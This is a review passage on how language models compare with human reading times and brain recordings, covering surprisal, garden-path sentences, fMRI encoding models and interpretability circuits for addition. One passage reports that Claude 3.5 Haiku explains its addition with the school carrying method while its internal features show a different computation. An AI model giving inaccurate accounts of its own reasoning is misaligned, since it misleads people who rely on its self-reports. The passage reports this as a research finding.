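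Training lowered the prediction loss both before and after the peak. Next-token prediction therefore made the models' expectations more like readers' until the peak, which came before 1% of training was complete, and less like readers' after it. A reviewer of the 2023 study noted that the peak might move if the regression included word frequency. At the reported peak, the models had trained on 2 billion tokens, which is more than ten times the number of words a child hears by age 12.

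### Facts and phrases in long-term memory

Oh and Schuler examined the errors of their regressions to find out which words caused the decline. The larger the model, the more the regressions underestimated reading times for names, other nouns and adjectives. The largest models' surprisal on these words was typically more than 2 bits below that of the smallest, a bigger gap than for the text as a whole. For instance, a model can easily predict "Presley" after "Elvis", but people take longer over a famous name than over a common noun phrase such as "a singer".

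An invented example shows why this worsens the fit. Suppose people slow down by 50 ms on a name and 20 ms on the word "would", and a small model gives these words surprisals of 10 and 4 bits. A rate of 5 ms per bit predicts both delays exactly. If a larger model gives them 4 and 3 bits, no single rate predicts both delays. At 10 ms per bit, the prediction is 10 ms too low for the name and 10 ms too high for "would". Oh and Schuler found both kinds of error, including predictions that were too high for function words such as modal verbs and conjunctions.

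Oh and Linzen attribute the models' low surprisal on names to a superhuman long-term memory. Someone who reads "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" can predict "Tupelo" only if they learned this fact and still remember it. The fact probably appeared many times in a model's training data. The same is true of idioms from dialects that a reader doesn't speak, and of documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which models can often continue word for word but most people can't.

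Škrjanec and Demberg gave language models extra training on biology and physics textbooks. A moderate amount made the models better at predicting the reading times of experts in those fields, but further training made them worse, as would be expected if the models had learned more than the experts knew.

Oh and Linzen also suspect the training objective. The loss rewards only the probability of the word that came next, so a model that has learned which city comes next gains nothing from giving probability to other plausible cities. People seem to have broader expectations. They read a word faster if it is related in meaning to what they expected, even if they would never have guessed that word. Oh and Linzen present this contrast between models' sharp predictions and people's broader ones as a hypothesis, and suggest a loss that gives partial credit for words with similar meanings.

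Researchers describe the evidence for the memory account as preliminary and correlational, because nobody has matched reading times to what each reader knew. They propose having people read sentences about real people and places and then asking them which facts were familiar.

### Short-term memory without decay

The second part of Oh and Linzen's account concerns memory for the text being read. Readers gradually forget the exact words of earlier sentences, but a Transformer keeps a separate representation of every token in its context window, and these don't fade. The window may hold thousands or even millions of tokens. If a recipe mentions onions and returns to them several thousand words later, the model can still use the first mention to predict the second.

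The difference is clearest when a text contains the same passage twice. Models give the words of the second copy probabilities close to 1, using copying circuits described in a later section. People guess the repeated words less accurately. They read the second copy faster than the first, but the gain is smaller than it would be if they remembered the passage verbatim.

Memory also affects how people connect words within a sentence. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", many readers lose track of which animal ate the malt. They slow down at the main verb, "ate", but the models' surprisal doesn't predict this slowdown. People also sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because the nearby singular noun "table" interferes with the plural subject. Transformers make far fewer of these agreement errors, possibly because they can look up many earlier words in parallel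 with little interference.

If models predict reading times poorly because they remember too much, limiting their memory should improve the predictions. Kuribayashi and colleagues found in 2022 that models predicted English and Japanese reading times better when they received only the last few words as context. Other researchers kept the full context but made the model's attention favour recent words, which also improved the fit. For nested sentences like the one about the rat, Hahn and colleagues reduced the influence of very common words, which people are less likely to retain, and this brought the model's predictions closer to readers' behaviour at the main verb. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) is consistent with these results, since an n-gram table uses only a few preceding words.

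In a 2025 experiment, however, Thamma and Heilbron gave Transformers a fleeting memory like that of humans, and the models learned language better but predicted reading times worse. It is also unclear what form a human-like memory limit should take. Most of these methods make a model's memory of words fade with distance, but people may forget whole phrases together or confuse similar ones.

Another approach is to train on less data. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, teams train models on 100 million words or fewer, and the models still learn a good deal of grammar. Oh and Linzen note that nobody yet knows whether restricting the training data removes the excess memory for facts or text.

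### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one structure and then turns out to have another. In "The old man the boat", most people first take "man" as a noun, but it is the verb. The National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* gives a milder example, "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Readers assume the hiker came across a dog until they reach "was" and have to reconsider.

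According to surprisal theory, "was" takes longer to read only because it is unexpected. *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power* (2024) describes how Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this with self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. The models predicted only about a thirtieth to a tenth of the actual slowdown. Either the models' probabilities differed from the readers', or surprisal is only part of what makes such sentences hard to read.

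In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities better by tracking the eyes of 368 people as they read whole sentences. One sentence was "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial". The key word is "deserves", where readers learn that the suspect didn't change the file. The control version had a comma after "changed", which removes the ambiguity.

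The researchers obtained surprisals from 409 sources, mostly different models or the same model at different stages of training. For each source, they estimated the effect of surprisal on reading time from 40 ordinary sentences, then used that estimate to predict reading times for the difficult sentences. If surprisal accounts for all the difficulty, the same number of milliseconds per bit should fit both sets. The table gives the average increase in reading time, relative to the controls, for three types of garden-path sentence.

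| Measure | Word | People | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then moved forward | Key word | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| | Next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of looking back | Key word | 92% | 8% |
| | Next word | 102% | 21% |
| Time before moving past the word, when the eyes looked back | Key word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| | Next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When people read on without looking back, models predicted about the right delay. But the models badly underestimated how often people looked back and how long they then spent rereading. A better model of the same kind is unlikely to close this gap. Even at a generous estimate of 12.4 ms per bit, a delay of 584 ms would require a surprisal difference of 47 bits, so the word would have to be about 140 trillion times less likely in the ambiguous sentence. The highest surprisal that the model behind this estimate gave any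 word in the experiment was 25 bits.

A different curve relating surprisal to reading time wouldn't help either. The researchers compared words in garden-path sentences with words in ordinary sentences that had the same GPT-2 surprisal. When that surprisal was between 12 and 15 bits, readers who looked back took an average of 1,840 ms to get past the next word in the garden-path sentences and 802 ms in the ordinary ones. Any curve that predicts the same time for words with the same surprisal must be wrong for at least one of these sentence types.

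Larger models and longer training made the predicted effects smaller. Oh and Linzen had suggested that models underestimate garden-path effects because they can track more possible structures at once than people can. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) calls this the parse multiplicity mismatch hypothesis. Timkey and colleagues included models that build explicit syntactic structures and could keep between one and 1,000 of them at a time. The number made little difference to the mismatch with human readers. Models that randomly lost earlier words did no better, so the memory limits that improve predictions for ordinary text don't solve this problem, at least in their current form.

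The most natural explanation is that two processes are involved. Predictability affects how quickly people recognise a word and fit it into the sentence. When a word doesn't fit the structure they have built, they sometimes go back and repair the structure, which takes much longer. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* supports this explanation using sentences whose verb doesn't agree with its subject. Predictability accounted for the modest delay at the verb when readers didn't report an error. When they did, the disruption was much greater than predictability could explain, and they looked back more often.

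The match for forward reading is less certain than the mismatch for rereading. The 17 ms delay at the key word has a 95% interval from 6 to 27 ms, so predictions well above or below 17 ms would also have counted as a match. In one type of sentence, the delay at the following word was 33 ms, but GPT-2 predicted only 11 ms.

Surprisal also reflects only one output of a model. A Transformer computes the probability of "deserves" before it receives the word, so it might then revise its interpretation of "the file" in its layers without changing that probability. The experiment shows that a model's next-word probabilities can't account for people's rereading, but it doesn't show whether the model makes any comparable repair. The mismatch matters in practice when developers use one model to simulate a person reading another model's instructions. The National Science Foundation warns that such a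 simulation may miss sentences that would confuse real users.

### Training a model on reading times

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any neural language model could explain garden-path effects through surprisal alone. They took three sizes of GPT-2 and trained them further on garden-path sentences from the study by Huang and colleagues, together with people's reading times. The training minimised

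average of (measured time − predicted time)² + λ‖β − β₀‖².

A regression predicts reading time from the model's surprisals and factors such as word length. β is the set of regression coefficients, including the milliseconds per bit, and β₀ is their values before the extra training. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the coefficients close to β₀. Without it, the model could lower its surprisal on ordinary words, which would raise the milliseconds per bit and inflate the predicted delay at the key word.

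The researchers tested each model on sentences it hadn't trained on, with different ambiguous verbs and key words. Before the extra training, GPT-2 small predicted 7% to 19% of the human slowdown at the word after the key word, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards it predicted 73% to 83%. It also got better at predicting reading times for ordinary stories. A version trained on only one type of garden-path sentence improved on the other two types as well.

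To check that the method couldn't reproduce just any reading difficulty, the team tested it on relative clauses. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", even though the extra words before it make the verb more predictable. Many researchers attribute the delay to the effort of retrieving "the reporter" from memory. Training on these sentences captured at most 22% of the effect and usually worsened predictions for ordinary text. Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether more data would change this.

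The result refutes the claim that no model of this kind could explain the slowdown, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction leads to such a model. The architecture stayed the same, but the new training objective was to match human reading times. This also made the model worse at predicting text. Its perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80, and its score on a test of grammatical knowledge fell from 0.82 to 0.80.

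Self-paced reading times also don't separate readers who only hesitate from those who have to revise their interpretation. GPT-2's original surprisals already predict roughly the right delay when the eyes move forward. If the extra training multiplied the effect of surprisal by four or more and the milliseconds per bit stayed the same, the predicted forward delay would be about 50 ms, well above the 17 ms that Timkey and colleagues measured. Testing the retrained models on the eye-tracking data would show whether they predict rereading better but forward reading worse.

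Yoshida and colleagues concede that their success creates a problem for surprisal theory. The theory requires only that some probability distribution predicts reading effort, and a flexible enough network might produce such a distribution for almost any pattern of reading times. To keep the theory testable, they suggest limiting where the probabilities can come from, for example to models trained only on natural text, in amounts similar to what a person encounters. Under that restriction, their own model would not count as evidence for the theory.

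### From correlation to a theory of processing

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to how the field uses surprisal. Hale's early work derived probabilities from an explicit grammar and parser, so a good fit supported particular claims about how people analyse sentences. Researchers now often calculate surprisal with dozens or hundreds of language models and look for the best fit to reading times. Some consider it an advantage that surprisal doesn't depend on any particular representation, but Buxó-Lugo and colleagues reply that every model has to use some representation to calculate its probabilities. GPT-2 and Pythia produce nearly the same probabilities but have very different internal states, so a correlation with reading times can't show which model's way of calculating surprisal, if either, resembles the human one.

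This criticism weakens the positive results more than the negative ones. If models with very different designs all predict forward reading about equally well, their success is weak evidence of how readers form expectations. But the failure to predict rereading occurred with all 409 sources of surprisal, so it doesn't depend on the choice of model.

Yoshida and colleagues' other proposal for making surprisal theory testable would address part of the objection. Researchers would have to claim that readers really represent several structures at once, each with its own probability, and look for evidence of this in the brain. Surprisal and repair would then be rival explanations of garden-path effects, because a reader who already has the correct structure of "the suspect changed the file" in mind doesn't need to build it when "deserves" appears.

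## Comparisons with brain recordings

Brain recordings provide many signals at once, whereas a reading time sums up everything a reader does with a word in a single number. Researchers can compare these signals with a model's internal activity as well as its output. They have repeatedly found that language models' activations predict brain activity better than older ways of describing a text do. Some concluded that brains and models share the objective of predicting the next word. Later work has considerably weakened that explanation, though part of the match remains.

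### Predictive processing as a theory of the brain

Predictive processing, or predictive coding, began as a theory of vision. *Language Processing as Cue Integration* describes a classic model by Rao and Ballard in which higher visual areas send predictions down to lower ones. The lower areas compare these predictions with their input and send up only the difference, the prediction error. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* explains how this applies to language. The levels run from sounds through syllables, words and phrases to meaning, and each level helps to predict the one below. A listener who has heard "She put the kettle" may expect the word "on", its vowel sound and a meaning related to making tea, all at the same time.

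A language model predicts only the next token. According to predictive coding, the brain predicts at every level, through all the senses, and over timescales from a fraction of a second to a whole episode of a story. The theory also holds that prediction errors are part of perception itself. A language model's errors change its weights during training, but a trained model doesn't use prediction errors to process a text. A standard Transformer passes information from its first layer to its last, and no layer sends a prediction back to an earlier one for comparison. A brain that works by predictive coding and a language model might therefore learn similar things about language but process a sentence quite differently.

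In *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales* (2021), Schmitt, Erb and colleagues looked for the many timescales in brain scans. They trained networks to predict the next word of a story at five stacked timescales and calculated surprisal at each. Surprisal at different timescales matched activity at different points along a path from the temporal to the parietal lobe. These matches appeared when the networks updated their longer-term context only at the boundaries between events. When the networks updated it continuously, only surprisal at the short timescales matched brain activity.

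### How an encoding model works

Most comparisons use an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) is a typical example.

1. Eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in a scanner, one word every half second. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. It took an image every two seconds, or 1,211 per person.
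2. A language model processes the same chapter. The researchers average its activations over the words shown during each image. Blood oxygen peaks about six seconds after a word appears, so they join each average to those for the previous five images.
3. For each voxel, a linear regression finds the weights *w* that best turn the activations *X* into the measured activity *y*.
4. The researchers fit the regression on three quarters of the chapter and predict the activity for the remaining quarter. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

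A small model such as GPT-2 has 768 activations per token in each layer, so six averages give 4,608 weights for every voxel. The training data contain only about 900 images. An ordinary regression could fit them perfectly and learn nothing but noise, so researchers use ridge regression, which minimises

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + α‖*w*‖².

The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers keep the map linear so that the regression can't do much of the computation itself. A sufficiently flexible map could derive grammar or meaning from the words alone.

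Brain recordings are so noisy that even a perfect model's raw score would be far below 1. Researchers therefore divide the raw score by a noise ceiling, which is an estimate of the highest score the data allow. One way to estimate it is to test how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used a ceiling of 0.32, so a raw correlation of 0.16 would become a score of 0.5. A model with an adjusted score of 1 has reached the estimated limit of the data, but it doesn't necessarily account for everything the brain does.

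### The case for a shared objective

Schrimpf and colleagues published the most influential comparison in 2021. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises it and reanalyses its data. Schrimpf's team tested how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. In the first, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. In the second, five people read 52 sentences while electrodes on the brain's surface recorded electrical activity. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, predicted the recordings best and reached 100% of the noise ceiling in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language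 comprehension mechanisms in the human brain".

In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues used electrodes that can follow brain activity from word to word. They reported that brain signals carry information about a word before the listener hears it, and that activity afterwards reflects how surprising the word was. A model's contextual representations, which change with the surrounding text, also fitted the signals better than a fixed representation of each word. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) reports that the early signal remained above chance after Goldstein's team removed simple information such as which words often follow each other. The paper describes the improvement from adding future words as small but statistically significant.

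In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) used much more data, with fMRI recordings from 304 people who each listened to about 26 minutes of stories. The activations of the eighth of GPT-2's 12 layers reached a correlation of 0.23 with brain activity in the best region, the superior temporal sulcus. They estimated that this was 60% of the explainable signal, though it is only about 5% of the raw variance.

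For each word, they then added to the regression the model's representations of the second to the eighth word after it, about three seconds of speech. This raised the average score by 23%, while adding random representations didn't help. The distance ahead that helped most was slightly longer in frontal regions than in temporal ones, by about one word in one comparison. Information about meaning was useful up to eight words ahead and information about syntax up to five. These results fit a hierarchy of predictions in the brain and suggest that a model trained only to predict the next word lacks something the brain has.

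Listeners heard those future words a few seconds later, which might have helped the regression. But a smaller gain remained when the researchers replaced the true words with ones GPT-2 had generated. They also trained GPT-2 further to predict its own eighth-layer representation of the word eight positions ahead, which improved the fit in frontal and parietal regions by a little over 2%. Training GPT-2 to anticipate distant words therefore helped much less than giving the regression information about them.

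### When the test data resemble the training data

Hadidi and colleagues found a serious problem in how Schrimpf's team had divided the data. Sentences were assigned to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both. Brain activity drifts slowly for reasons that may have nothing to do with the text. If a voxel's activity stays near 1 throughout one passage and near −1 throughout the next, a regression trained on three sentences from a passage can predict the voxel's activity for the fourth using only information about which passage the sentence came from.

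To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about language. It gives similar activations to neighbouring sentences and unrelated activations to sentences from different passages. With shuffled data, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, this model's score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

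They repeated the main comparisons with whole passages, sentences or stories held out. Models that predicted the next word better no longer predicted brain activity reliably better. The two abilities were correlated only if the comparison included static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. Transformers trained on next-token prediction also didn't consistently outperform recurrent networks or Transformers trained to fill in masked words. Schrimpf's team had represented each sentence by the activations for its last token, which put the models trained on masked words at a disadvantage in the passage data.

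Even when the data are split properly, simpler features explain much of GPT2-XL's success in predicting brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues tried to predict that activity from the position of a word or sentence in the text and the rate at which words appeared. For the passages, they added static word vectors.

| Recordings | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance covered by nearness in time (shuffled data) | Share covered by the simple features (whole units held out) |
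|---|---|---|
| fMRI, passages | over 80% | over 85% |
| Electrodes, sentences | over 50% | over 80% |
| fMRI, stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Position and word rate explained more than 98% of the good match that Schrimpf's team had also reported for Transformers with random weights. That match had seemed to show that the architecture itself was brain-like. Position may still be a proxy for real language processing, since activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning.

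These findings apply to three small datasets. Hadidi and colleagues stress that most studies of other data hold out continuous stretches of text for testing, and that studies with larger samples and longer stories often find that better predictors match the brain better. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) compared 32 architectures at 100 stages of training. The correlation between a model's accuracy at predicting words and its match with the brain was 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Untrained networks' scores for matching the brain averaged only about 0.02. Prediction and brain alignment are therefore probably related in some data, but the relationship needs an explanation.

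### Features that are useful for many tasks

Antonello and Huth offer an explanation that doesn't require the brain to predict words. To predict text well, a model has to represent parts of speech, topics, what pronouns refer to and much else. A brain that understands language needs to represent many of the same things.

They tested this with fMRI recordings from five people who listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They took 97 representations of the same stories from language models, translation models, grammatical taggers and word vectors, and measured how well each predicted brain activity. These scores had a correlation of 0.847 with how well a representation predicted the next word, and 0.864 with how well it predicted the other representations, a measure of how generally useful its information is. The difference between the two correlations wasn't statistically significant.

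As a deliberately absurd comparison, Antonello and Huth also measured how well each representation predicted the activations of a model that translates English into German. These scores had a correlation of 0.780 with the brain scores. If such a correlation implied a shared objective, the brain would be trying to translate English into German when it listens to English, but none of the five listeners spoke fluent German.

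Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layers are best at predicting the next word, but the match with the brain peaked 60% to 80% of the way through the network and then dropped sharply. They also fitted separate regressions on the ninth layer of the smallest GPT-2, on its twelfth and last layer, and on both together. The twelfth layer explained no significant variance beyond what the ninth explained, though it might have if even one brain region represented next-word predictions.

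This is good evidence against the idea that the brain's activity largely consists of predictions like GPT-2's output. It is weaker evidence about learning. GPT-2 acquired its middle layers through next-token prediction, so the brain could also learn by prediction and use what it has learned for other purposes. Antonello and Huth acknowledge that prediction could be an objective of the language system, or could occur at a more abstract level than words, but they object that these versions of the theory are too vague to test. They don't claim to have refuted predictive coding, but their criticism of the evidence for it also applies to the signals that Goldstein's team found before a word, because a rich representation of what has just happened contains information about what comes next even if the brain isn't predicting it.

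In 2024, Merlin and Toneva tested the explanation another way, by removing the effect of word prediction from the comparison between GPT-2 and the Harry Potter recordings and checking whether any alignment remained. López-Cardona and colleagues report that alignment in language regions persisted after controls for both prediction performance and information about individual words. Something else in the activations must account for the remaining alignment.

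Part of the match between language models and brain activity may come from conceptual meaning. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used scans of 17 people who saw each of 180 concepts in a sentence, in a cloud of related words and as a labelled picture. The researchers measured how similarly each voxel responded to the concepts in the three formats. All 15 models, including those trained only on text, predicted activity better in voxels that responded more consistently across formats, even in regions that respond only weakly to language. A model can evidently learn from text some of the distinctions that the brain makes between concepts, but these results don't show much about whether the two reach them by the same steps.

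### Training data, size and saturation

Brain alignment seems to level off as models get better at prediction, whereas it should keep rising if the objective explained the match. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024), Hosseini and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model trained on about 100 million words, an amount comparable to a child's exposure, predicted fMRI responses to sentences nearly as well as any of their models. López-Cardona and colleagues add that models trained on billions of words predicted text better but did not match the brain better. The fit to reading times, by contrast, declines with further training.

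This makes the huge training sets of current models less of an obstacle to comparing them with people. But the study used the same passage recordings, and Hadidi and colleagues list it among those that used shuffled data. Slow drift in brain activity could have hidden real differences between models, so the plateau needs to be confirmed with whole passages held out.

Evidence about model size is mixed. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, Antonello and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy at predicting brain recordings rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size would add roughly the same gain. Parra cites another study in which alignment grew with size but leveled off at around human-level linguistic competence. Lin and colleagues questioned whether the growth reflects learning, since larger models also give the regression more activations to use. When they compared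 trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

The training data matters as well as the objective. Parra compared 19 language models with three Transformers trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences instead of sentences. The protein models had a similar architecture and the same objective as some of the language models, but they showed no match with brain activity. A model therefore has to learn to predict human language to align with the brain's language areas. Parra used recordings of six people from one of the datasets that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed. Simple features explain much of the signal in that dataset, so it is uncertain how much of the language models' match remains after accounting for them.

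Post-training may also affect brain alignment. Aw and colleagues reported that instruction tuning improved it by 6% on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of the same size.

### A test with stricter conditions

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) proposes a much more demanding test, L-PACT, which requires a model to meet four main conditions.

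- Its activations must predict held-out brain activity better than simple features and the best of several control models.
- Its pattern of matches across recording sites must resemble the way those sites relate to one another in the brain.
- Removing one kind of information, such as surprisal or syntactic boundaries, must particularly harm predictions of the corresponding brain signals.
- Its score must come close enough to the reliability of the brain recordings.

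The controls are severe. One keeps the model's activations in order but shifts them along the recording, so that they no longer belong to the words the person heard. Others shuffle the words or replace the activations with random numbers that change equally slowly. A result must also survive these controls overall and replicate across recording sessions. Jia writes the rule as a product,

G = g₁g₂g₃g₄cρ,

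in which every factor is 0 or 1. A single failure makes the result 0, however good the other scores are.

Jia applied the test to three datasets of electrode and MEG recordings from 30 participants in all. None of the 146 final comparisons met any of the four main conditions, and the controls explained the apparent match in every case.

This result is a reason not to treat a raw score as proof of alignment, but it isn't strong evidence that models and brains have nothing in common. Jia used already processed data, and few recordings were suitable for every stage. The comparison of patterns across sites used 11, 5 and 1 recording sessions from the three datasets. One MEG dataset accounts for 134 of the 146 final comparisons. The six models were also small, with at most about 1.7 billion parameters.

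The rule would miss many real matches. If a true match had an 80% chance of meeting each of the six requirements, and these chances were independent, it would meet all six only 26% of the time. To check that the method could detect known signals, Jia ran it on a simulation with an implanted signal, which passed all four main conditions. When Jia used real brain recordings in place of a model, they passed the comparison of patterns in one dataset but not in another. Jia didn't test the recordings on the first and third conditions, so nobody knows whether another human brain would pass the whole test.

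The raw scores give more reason for caution, because only 35 of 414 were positive before Jia applied any controls. Activations with no information about the brain should produce more positive correlations than that by chance, although the scores aren't independent of one another. Something in the processed data or the fitting procedure may have kept Jia from finding even the ordinary match that other researchers find.

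### Making models less brain-like

The studies so far only measure how well models match brain recordings. Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead trained models to lose that match, to test whether the information that predicts brain activity contributes to a model's language ability. They used GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and BERT (which learned to fill in masked words). The brain data were the Harry Potter recordings and recordings of six people reading stories from a radio programme.

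Each model had a second output that learned to predict the reader's brain activity. During training, gradient reversal flipped the sign of the signal that this output sent back into the network. The output kept learning to predict brain activity while the rest of the network changed to make that harder. Training also kept the usual prediction loss to preserve the model's ability to predict text. Control models went through the same training with the brain images in scrambled order, so they had no real brain information to remove.

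Merlin and Toneva kept only the pairs of models in which brain alignment differed significantly but prediction of held-out text did not. For BERT and the Harry Potter recordings, this left the models for six of the eight participants. They tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, word meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. The less brain-aligned models did significantly worse overall. The drop was clearest in syntax and meaning, though no single area showed a significant difference when the researchers averaged over all models and recordings.

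The effect was clearest for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance with the Harry Potter recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the radio stories, where the training had removed less brain alignment. In a complementary experiment, models trained to better match brain activity outperformed the controls in every setting. But they didn't always outperform the original models, so some of their advantage over the controls may be due to the extra training damaging the controls.

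Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is important for linguistic competence. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that some of the information useful for predicting brain activity is also useful for language tasks. Antonello and Huth's explanation would also predict this, because removing whatever predicts a reader's brain activity will tend to remove general information about words and grammar. The scrambled images control for the effects of extra training but not for the loss of useful information. A more informative control would be to remove information that predicts something else about the text, such as the activations of an English-to-German translation model, and test whether competence falls as much.

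The experiment also shows that models can predict text about equally well but differ internally. Researchers could read less linguistic information from the activations of the models that matched brain recordings less closely.

### What a linear prediction score shows about mechanism

If a weighted sum of a model's activations predicts brain activity well on properly held-out data, the activations contain information that varies with that activity. Comparing regressions can narrow down what that information is. If contextual activations predict activity that static word vectors and position can't, the brain signal probably depends on context. Such comparisons can also provide evidence against a theory. For example, GPT-2's last layer added no predictive power, which is evidence against the theory that the brain mainly represents next-word predictions.

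The score doesn't show how either system arrived at the information. The two people who add 47 and 38, one in columns and the other by rounding, both represent those numbers and then the answer, 85. A linear map could use these shared quantities to predict much of one person's brain activity from the other's, even though only the first carries a 1 and only the second thinks of 87. To tell the methods apart, researchers would have to isolate the small part of the signal that reflects the intermediate steps. In the Harry Potter recordings, each fMRI image covers four words and blood flow blurs the timing further, so researchers can't recover the order of steps within a word. Electrodes and MEG are fast enough to follow that order, but a linear map may still succeed by using information that the model and the brain share, even if they compute it differently.

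Researchers need interventions as well as correlations to identify a mechanism. Antonello and Huth suggest that finding a neural circuit that encodes prediction as an objective of language learning would be strong evidence for predictive coding, but researchers have little direct access to the brain's language circuits. In an artificial network, they can change any activation and observe the effect on the output.

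## Mechanisms found inside language models

Researchers have changed language models' activations to work out parts of how the models add numbers, choose rhymes, copy repeated text and break lines. A model's method can be very different from the one people learn at school, even when the model's own explanation gives the school method. Other findings look more human-like, including a 2026 claim that models have a counterpart to the brain's "global workspace". For many of these tasks, though, researchers understand the human mechanism less well than the model's.

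### How researchers find and test a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a model that together cause a particular behaviour. Circuits are hard to describe in terms of single neurons, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a more readable copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). This replacement model uses 30 million features in place of the neurons, with only a few active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a certain rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed how the active features influenced one another and the output.

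Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". This suggests that Haiku isn't just recalling a similar sentence it memorised, although a more direct shortcut operates alongside these two steps.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it output "Sacramento". Haiku must therefore have used the intermediate step, though the test doesn't rule out other routes to the answer.

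The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from the successes, and even these explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also omit how the model computes where to attend, so they can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, adds some of the missing attention computations.

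Haiku is also a post-trained model. A circuit found in it may have come from next-token prediction, from later training or from both.

### Addition

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and found two groups of features working in parallel. One group estimates the size of the answer. In this group, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other group handles only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

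When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same estimating and last-digit features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the changes training made to its weights. The model therefore learned from human text how people describe addition, but did not learn to add that way, at least for a sum it does in one pass.

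The last-digit feature is active in citations of the journal *Polymer* as well as in sums written with a plus sign. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can work out a volume's year by adding its number to 1959. For volume 36, the last two digits of the year are again 36 + 59, or 95. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

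Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a geometric account of addition in language models in 2025. In their account, a model represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line. The model adds two numbers by adding their angles on the circles, much as one adds hours on a clock face, so they called this the Clock algorithm. On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360° × n/T. The table shows 6 + 8 on the four circles that Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) uses as its example.

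| Period of the circle | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | It leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° after a full turn | It ends in 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | It is 14, or close to 14 |

The largest circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, suspects that large circles are imprecise. On the smallest circle, 14 is directly opposite 13 and 15, so the model can easily tell 14 from either.

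Goodfire found a group of neurons in the eighteenth layer of Llama 3.1 8B that computes small sums in parallel. The model uses the same neurons for weekdays and months. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. Shifting the circles that represent the output made the model name a different month, but only when the researchers enlarged the circles to many times their natural size. They describe their account as compelling but incomplete.

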